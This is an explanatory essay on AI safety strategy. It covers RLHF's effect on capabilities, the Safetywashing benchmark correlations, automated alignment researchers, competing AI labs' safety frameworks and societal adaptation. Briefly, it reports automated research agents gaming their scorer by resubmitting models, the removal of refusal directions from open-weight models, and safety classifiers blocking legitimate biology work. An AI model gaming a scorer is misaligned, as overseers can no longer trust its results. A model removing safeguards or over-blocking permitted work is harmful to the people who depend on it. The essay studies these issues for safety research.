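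Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments, thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He asked why, if RLHF was bound to happen, no capability-focused laboratory had set it up in the years since GPT-3. Anthropic had set it up, but largely with the same people.

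Their views ended up closer than they had started. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

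What still divided them was whether OpenAI could have made an equally successful ChatGPT by training it only to imitate good conversations. There are three pieces of evidence, and none of them settles it:

- OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the two may also have had different training data.
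- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.
- In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time to one that had only imitated good answers.

The 73% figure suggests that imitation was a weaker but usable substitute. The figure comes from ordinary requests, though, and Habryka's point was that a company can't sell a chatbot that embarrasses it when users provoke it. His case is probably stronger on that narrower point than on the $10 billion, because ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a better model than GPT-3. Measuring the delay in weeks also leaves out his main worry, that more companies would join the race.

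Christiano conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF worked only on models after GPT-3, so he and his colleagues could have done other work while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. He also thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm concerned their help in training large language models, more than RLHF. This complicates the claim that safety researchers need access to strong models, since wanting to study such models is a reason to help build them.

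### Measuring the two sides

Differential development means favouring protective technology over dangerous technology, so that the protection is ready in time. In AI, the same work often produces both, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability. A capability externality is the capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect. Much of the harm from it falls on other people.

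Judging the balance requires telling safety gains apart from capability gains. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the usual safety benchmarks can do this. The study used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. It put the scores on a common scale and calculated their first principal component, the weighted combination along which the models differed most. Each model's value on this component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, became its capability score. The study then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

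| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations in a way people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
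| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the four safety benchmarks at the top of the table are in effect capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of safety benchmarks were like this. A company can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

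Even the formula used to measure calibration can affect how closely the result tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. If one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second looks far better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

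But a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular method does. TruthfulQA scores closely track capability, yet InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on the benchmark about twice as often as GPT-3 without being larger. Researchers can separate a method's effect from that of the model's capability by testing the method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues accept this but aren't confident the practice will last, because robustness researchers had earlier drifted away from measures that controlled for capability.

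The strongest models in that study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier, but later work has mostly supported its warning. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour.

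The precise correlations are less stable, so one measured on last year's models is a poor guide to this year's. Wang and colleagues re-ran R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that models correctly passed had a correlation of 0.16 with the same test, down from 0.85 in the first nine models.

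Safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing, even after the effect of capability is removed from their scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently, while those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often did not. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL, But Direction Depends* (2026) reanalysed the Safetywashing data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak benchmarks, many of the benchmarks that don't track capability barely correlate with one another. Researchers can measure how much a method reduces deception or jailbreaks, but they have no single measure of how much it improves safety overall.

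### Interpretability

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it had no established benchmarks. Estimates of how much interpretability adds to capability are still largely guesswork.

Researchers do check whether their safety methods reduce a model's capability. *SEDATE* (2026) describes a safety method that acts on a core set of neurons, and compares seven models with and without it on five ordinary tasks, including reading comprehension and school mathematics. But no benchmark run on those seven models could detect an externality, such as another team reading about the neurons and using the idea to train a better model.

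Safety findings can also help attackers. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Developers can strengthen that direction to resist jailbreaks, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove it. Removing it makes the model more dangerous without making it more capable, so someone who counted only capability externalities would miss this harm. Ren and colleagues found that steering a model's internal representations can also make it more honest in their tests. Work that locates one bad behaviour in a model probably helps capability less than work that explains how models learn.

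### Automated safety research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models now help develop their successors and asks whether these models can help safety researchers as much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests this on ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and jailbreaks. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

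For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. For example, raising a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The program took a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. It also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

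Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found methods that reduced all ten alignment failures studied. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison favours the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point this out and read the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. They also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher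 score by chance.

Outsiders could have done most of this work, since it tested small models that anyone can download and the agents ran on a commercial model. But only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to, could have run the last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

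The same tools could almost certainly speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but nothing in the cycle of proposing, training and scoring is specific to safety. Someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks would have an automated capability researcher, and the code is public. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had similar agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that already concerns both safety and capability. Developers need a solution to control systems they cannot check themselves, but it would also let them get more out of a strong model with cheap supervision.

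Automation may even favour capability, because agents improve whatever they can score quickly, and capability is easier to score than most of the failures people fear. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly, since some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, that a developer becomes confident its next model is safe when it isn't. Much safety research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

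*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, because automated researchers could also do a huge amount of work to improve the methods for checking research. The most valuable human work for differential development may therefore be building tests for failures that nobody can yet measure. Some people would go further and make companies wait before using new models in their own research.

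### A test for dual-purpose research

One can judge a project by comparing how far it brings each side forward. Suppose it makes a needed safety method available *x* days sooner and dangerous capability *y* days sooner. The safety method helps only if whoever builds the dangerous system uses it, which has probability *p*. The project gives the world more time to prepare if

*px* > *y*

To take invented numbers, if *x* is 60, *y* is 10 and *p* is one half, the project gains 30 days and loses 10. It stops being worthwhile if *p* falls below one in six. A method that improves products has a larger *y*, but it may also have a much larger *p*, as RLHF did, because companies adopt it without persuasion.

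Both *x* and *y* depend on what would have happened without the project. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit. The inequality supports his reply. If another team would have done the same work in a quarter of the time, *x* and *y* both shrink by the same factor, to 15 and 2.5 days, which still leaves a gain, though a smaller one.

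The answer can change if others would have done only one part of the work. If other safety researchers would soon have found the protective part anyway, *x* falls to 15 while *y* stays at 10, and the project does harm. If product teams would soon have found the profitable part, *y* falls towards zero and the project looks better. So a safety researcher should prefer the part of a problem that nobody else has a reason to work on. With RLHF, many companies would have paid for a model that followed instructions, but far fewer had a reason to find out where the method fails.

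## Whether competition spreads good practice or wears it down

A careful company that enters the race and becomes a leader is supposed to push its rivals to adopt its good practices, which Amodei calls the race to the top. Competition can also lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its precautions for fear of losing ground to rivals that take fewer.

### How each race would work

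Amodei explains that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then lead the others to copy it. He describes four channels:

- Recruits: talented people prefer a responsible employer, so rivals copy its practices to compete for staff.
- Customers: buyers sometimes reward a practice in the same way.
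- Published methods: other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor has published it.
- Public risk analyses: when a company explains in detail what its models could do, outsiders can oversee the industry better.

Dario Amodei's most detailed example of competition spreading good practice is recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. But he names no practice that spread this way, and the candidates are speaking up at his request. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in will cite whatever Anthropic is proud of, giving rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

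The race to the bottom works mainly through the cost of delay. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* to run and holds up a release by *d* weeks, and each week of delay costs the company *v* in lost business. The safeguard also brings in recruits, customers and goodwill worth *b*. A company that cares only about its business will adopt the safeguard if

*b* > *c* + *dv*

Recruits and customers who value safety raise a safeguard's benefit to the company, *b*. Published methods lower its direct cost, *c*, and the delay it causes, *d*, for every company that comes later. A fast rival raises the cost of each week of delay, *v*, because customers who would have waited can now buy elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10, *c* is 2 and *d* is four weeks. If *v* is 1, the safeguard costs 6 in total and the company keeps it. If a rival catches up and *v* rises to 3, the total is 14 and the company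 drops it. If someone then publishes a method that halves the delay, the total falls to 8 and the safeguard is worth using again. A company that values safety for its own sake will accept some loss, but a fast enough rival can still make the loss too large.

The benefit *b* also changes as a practice spreads. While only one company has the practice, recruits who care about it can find it only there. Once every company has it, recruits can no longer choose an employer on that basis, and the practice lasts only if dropping it would hurt a company.

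thezvi's larger objection is that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to adopt them doesn't make up for speeding those rivals towards superintelligence. Someone who thought the standards nearly sufficient could reasonably disagree.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish the safeguards that each capability requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

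Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

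That similarity suggests imitation, but governments were also encouraging such policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for them in 2023. OpenAI's framework came after both Anthropic's policy and the British campaign, so the timing can't show which influenced it more. The companies may also have shared a concern and a source for their ideas. Holden Karnofsky, who helped come up with responsible scaling policies, was not working at Anthropic when it adopted its own.

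Government pressure is easier to see in the next wave. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the deadline, more than a year after Anthropic published its policy.

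California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since made frameworks a matter of regulation. Williams and Freund say the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals partly by giving lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of influence, but it owes little to competition for recruits or customers. Once a law requires a framework, we can't tell from a company's publishing one whether competition would have led it to do so.

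A company can also publish a framework quickly and spend little more on it until a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, cost more to run. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and says that some other companies now use similar ones. But in a post on X, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's classifiers block so much legitimate biology that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Rivals seem to have copied the method but apply it less strictly, which some customers evidently prefer.

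### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people.

The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quoted him that August in an article reporting that at least eight more researchers had left. A few days after the resignations, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that share, according to people familiar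 with its work. Quartz, citing the same reporting, added that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The shortfall depends partly on what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. At 5% a year, spread evenly, the team would have received about 4% over ten months. If the New Yorker's figure is right, it got at most half of that. All these figures come from unnamed people, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

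Leike's remark about products fits a race to the bottom, but for most of those ten months no rival had a stronger model on the market than OpenAI. Conflict within OpenAI could also explain the team's shortage of chips. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him, and Goldman reports that Sutskever seemed to disappear from the company afterwards. A team whose leader had lost that fight might well have gone short even without competition. The episode is good evidence that an expensive safety promise can fail within a year, but much weaker evidence that competitors caused the failure.

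Leike's departure from OpenAI also shows the limits of competition for recruits as a way to spread good practice. He joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving, so OpenAI lost a leading researcher to a rival by neglecting his team. Losing him and the others did not lead OpenAI to restore the promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale its models faster than it could meet the required safety procedures. It called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels.

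The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

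Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months and set itself public safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

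Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
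- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, although the pressure to cut precautions is greatest then.

Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that a company which stopped training frontier models while others went ahead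 would have no real credibility to talk about risks.

Some of the reasons have little to do with rivals. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, even though the tests don't establish that it is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Some of the strictest security measures are also beyond any single company. RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". And according to Karnofsky, the old policy put pressure on staff to underplay what a model could do, because an honest answer might have stopped the company's work.

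Anthropic's main reason for the change is close to the definition of a race to the bottom. The company also ended its promise early, over the mere prospect of careless rivals, when it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". However, it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not have followed. Transformer replies that "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot". This is right about the pause, because Anthropic was always able to stop training, but less fair about security that no company can yet achieve.

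Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. If the companies that copied Anthropic's promises also copy its retreat, competition can weaken safety commitments instead of strengthening them. But Version 3.0 also adds a promise that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is no higher than it was for the competitor. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

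The public goals have had mixed results. Anthropic (2026) reports in its roadmap that it moved the first phase of some ambitious security projects from May to September because it wanted the staff for other security work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated way to find holes in its safeguards almost three months early. In November, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No known rule required this delay, so a company can evidently hold back without having promised to.

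### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress, and the text leaked. Anthropic responded to the resulting criticism, but on 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered him on X two days later. The table gives Calvin's complaints and Amodei's answers as thezvi summarises them.

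| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3.0 dropped the promise to slow or stop | The company needed flexibility |
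| A separate, weaker compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use | The company needed flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blamed hacking by Claude on badly configured tests, and Anthropic later retreated from it | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The draft bill would override state laws and make it very hard to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

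Amodei replied by listing nine decisions from the same year that he said had cost Anthropic business and made AI safer. The company supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, kept its biological safeguards strict, and held back its Mythos models from general release for about four months. Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon, which wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". It backed export controls on chips, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and published long reports on the risks of its models. It also gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

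Calvin and Amodei agree that Anthropic handled the letter, the remark and the bill badly, though Amodei puts it more mildly. Amodei also says that Calvin himself had mentioned the risk reports. thezvi, who is often harsh about Anthropic, accepts that the company made substantial sacrifices in the decisions on Amodei's list, but thinks other considerations forced several of those decisions.

The other six complaints remain in dispute, more over strategy than facts. Amodei says that many of the things Calvin objects to follow from the race to the top, which works far better for a company at the frontier. On that view, Anthropic needs chips and computing power to have influence, while Calvin counts them as evidence that it is racing.

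Anthropic still has to pay for the deals, so Amodei's point that they came before his call for a slower pace doesn't settle this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the company expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. It cannot cancel about 80% of this or must pay it even if the computing power goes unused, and that portion averages about $800 million a week. Anthropic's existing models would still earn money during a pause, but such large fixed costs make each week without a new model hurt the company more.

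Anthropic's draft bill matters most for the race to the top, because the company had justified dropping its pause by saying that no company could solve the problem alone. Williams and Freund argued that by this logic Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that only the Commerce Department could act, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

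thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, doubts that the bill would make people safer than no law at all, given the state laws it would override. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, was kinder. Bullock found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. He added that even someone who took safety seriously might limit the shutdown power for fear that a president would use it against a company he disliked. After the clash with the Pentagon, Anthropic had some reason for that fear.

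Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and promised to revise the part on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing a stronger law that would limit the speed of development, and he opposed any broad override of state law. Public criticism may have contributed to this, though in September he had already begun to argue for a slower pace.

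### What would tell the two races apart

Whether competition spreads good practice or wears it down, we would expect companies to adopt practices that take little money or time, so the dozen published frameworks don't show which is happening. A better test is whether companies copy an expensive or time-consuming practice when no government has asked them to.

Amodei's own list is discouraging on this point. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including those that operate through third countries. OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, according to thezvi, and competitors use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Anthropic's decisions are good evidence that it will give up revenue for what it thinks is right, but the race to the top is a claim about other companies, and they did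 not follow in these cases. When Anthropic did change what its rivals must do, as with SB 53, it did so through a law.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, are a more hopeful case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Giving outsiders that much access is a real burden for a company. But by then the White House had called for similar steps across the industry, so government pressure may again explain part of OpenAI's decision.

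It is also unclear whether a practice lasts when a rival pulls ahead. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that the race to the top works only for a company at the frontier. Amodei's post says only that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" there, and his November essay says that the approach still works to some extent from behind. The difference matters because, if a company's good practices have influence only while it leads, a company that falls behind has a safety argument for cutting its safeguards to catch up.

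There has been no clean test so far, because OpenAI neglected its superalignment team while it was ahead, and Anthropic dropped its pause before the rival it feared had appeared. A test may be close, since Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a less careful developer takes a clear lead and Anthropic keeps its classifiers as strict as before, that will be evidence against a race to the bottom. If Anthropic loosens them, or releases a model it would otherwise have held back, outsiders should be able to find out why. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic relies on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead despite high risk across the industry, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report.

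## What it means for society to adapt to a new AI capability

A company's safeguards protect people only from its own models. If Anthropic's classifiers stop a criminal from using Claude to break into a hospital's network, he can wait until another developer offers a similar model without them. By then the hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on what any AI company does.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Training a model to refuse requests or limiting who can use it is therefore not adaptation. Similarly, in climate policy, cutting emissions reduces warming, while building a sea wall reduces the damage from whatever warming happens.

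Bernardi and colleagues think society needs adaptation as well as safeguards, because safeguards will cover less of the risk over time. They cite one estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models by 2024, each with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers leave safeguards out, and users can often remove them from open-weight models. Safeguards also block good uses along with bad ones, as Anthropic's biology classifiers do.

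### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability reaches users, someone uses it dangerously, and a first harmful event follows, which leads to wider damage. Safeguards and access limits act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

The paper's running example is spear phishing, which means sending emails written to trick a particular person. In the example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

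| Step | What happens | Adaptive response |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends convincing emails to the staff | Avoidance: the company makes staff names and addresses harder to find, and the state threatens punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: the company trains its staff, flags suspicious emails, and lets few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
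| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: the company has planted false documents among the real ones, and its government gives engineers reasons not to work for the buyer |

Punishment counts as avoidance, although it comes after the crime, because it works mainly by deterring the next criminal.

An invented example shows how the responses combine. Suppose criminals send companies 1,000 such emails a month, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The monthly damage is $1 million. If AI triples the number of emails and doubles their success rate, the damage rises to $6 million. Now suppose avoidance cuts the emails from 3,000 to 2,000, defence brings the success rate back to 2%, and remedies halve the cost of each success. The damage returns to $1 million, although no measure cut the number of emails, the success rate or the cost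 per success by more than half.

### Resilience and how to measure it

Each new capability can bring new risks, so society has to adapt repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work.

The measurements then feed into the next round. Resilience, in their definition, is a society's capacity to keep going through this cycle. A country that has adapted well to phishing may still lack resilience if adapting took twenty years and the next threat would take another twenty.

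Carrying out a response can take much longer than finding one. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. The people who know about a danger may fail to convince those who have to act, organisations may lack money or staff, and some responses work only if several countries cooperate.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how ready a country is. They group their indicators under three headings:

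- Vulnerability covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after an attack, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers want.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological attacks. One international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some indicators were very indirect. For example, they used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

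The trial found specific gaps, including that Australia has no rule requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. But Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, and without a baseline or figures for other countries they couldn't judge whether it was resilient enough. They call the exercise preliminary. It shows that someone can fill in the framework, but a real test would check whether countries with better results suffer less harm.

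They also suggest that developers could use such assessments to set safeguards, for instance by making a model refuse more hacking requests in countries with weak defences. This would help less than it seems to, because an attacker in a well-defended country can attack a badly defended one.

### The adaptation buffer

Whether society adapts in time depends partly on how long a dangerous capability stays with the company that first develops it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet. Toner thinks society should use this time to build defences. She rejects trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading, because the controls would have to become more intrusive as the capabilities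 became cheaper.

The reason they become cheaper is the subject of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A developer's money *i* buys an amount of computation *f*ₕ(*i*), and training turns this into a model with performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and find new capabilities first.

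As an invented example of the access effect, suppose a hacking capability costs $100 million to develop and the cost falls fourfold each year. A company with $50 million can match it after six months, one with $10 million after about 20 months, and a hobbyist with $100,000 after five years. But if the company with $50 million publishes its weights, the hobbyist also has the capability after six months. The buffer therefore ends for everyone as soon as any follower publishes its weights.

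Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Suppose defenders need nine months to secure critical systems against a new capability. If they start on the day it appears in a closed model, and an open-weight model matches it four months later, the systems are exposed for five months. The table shows variations on this example.

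| What the first developer or the defenders do | Repairs start (month) | Repairs end (month) | Attackers get the capability (month) | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer warns defenders at once | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
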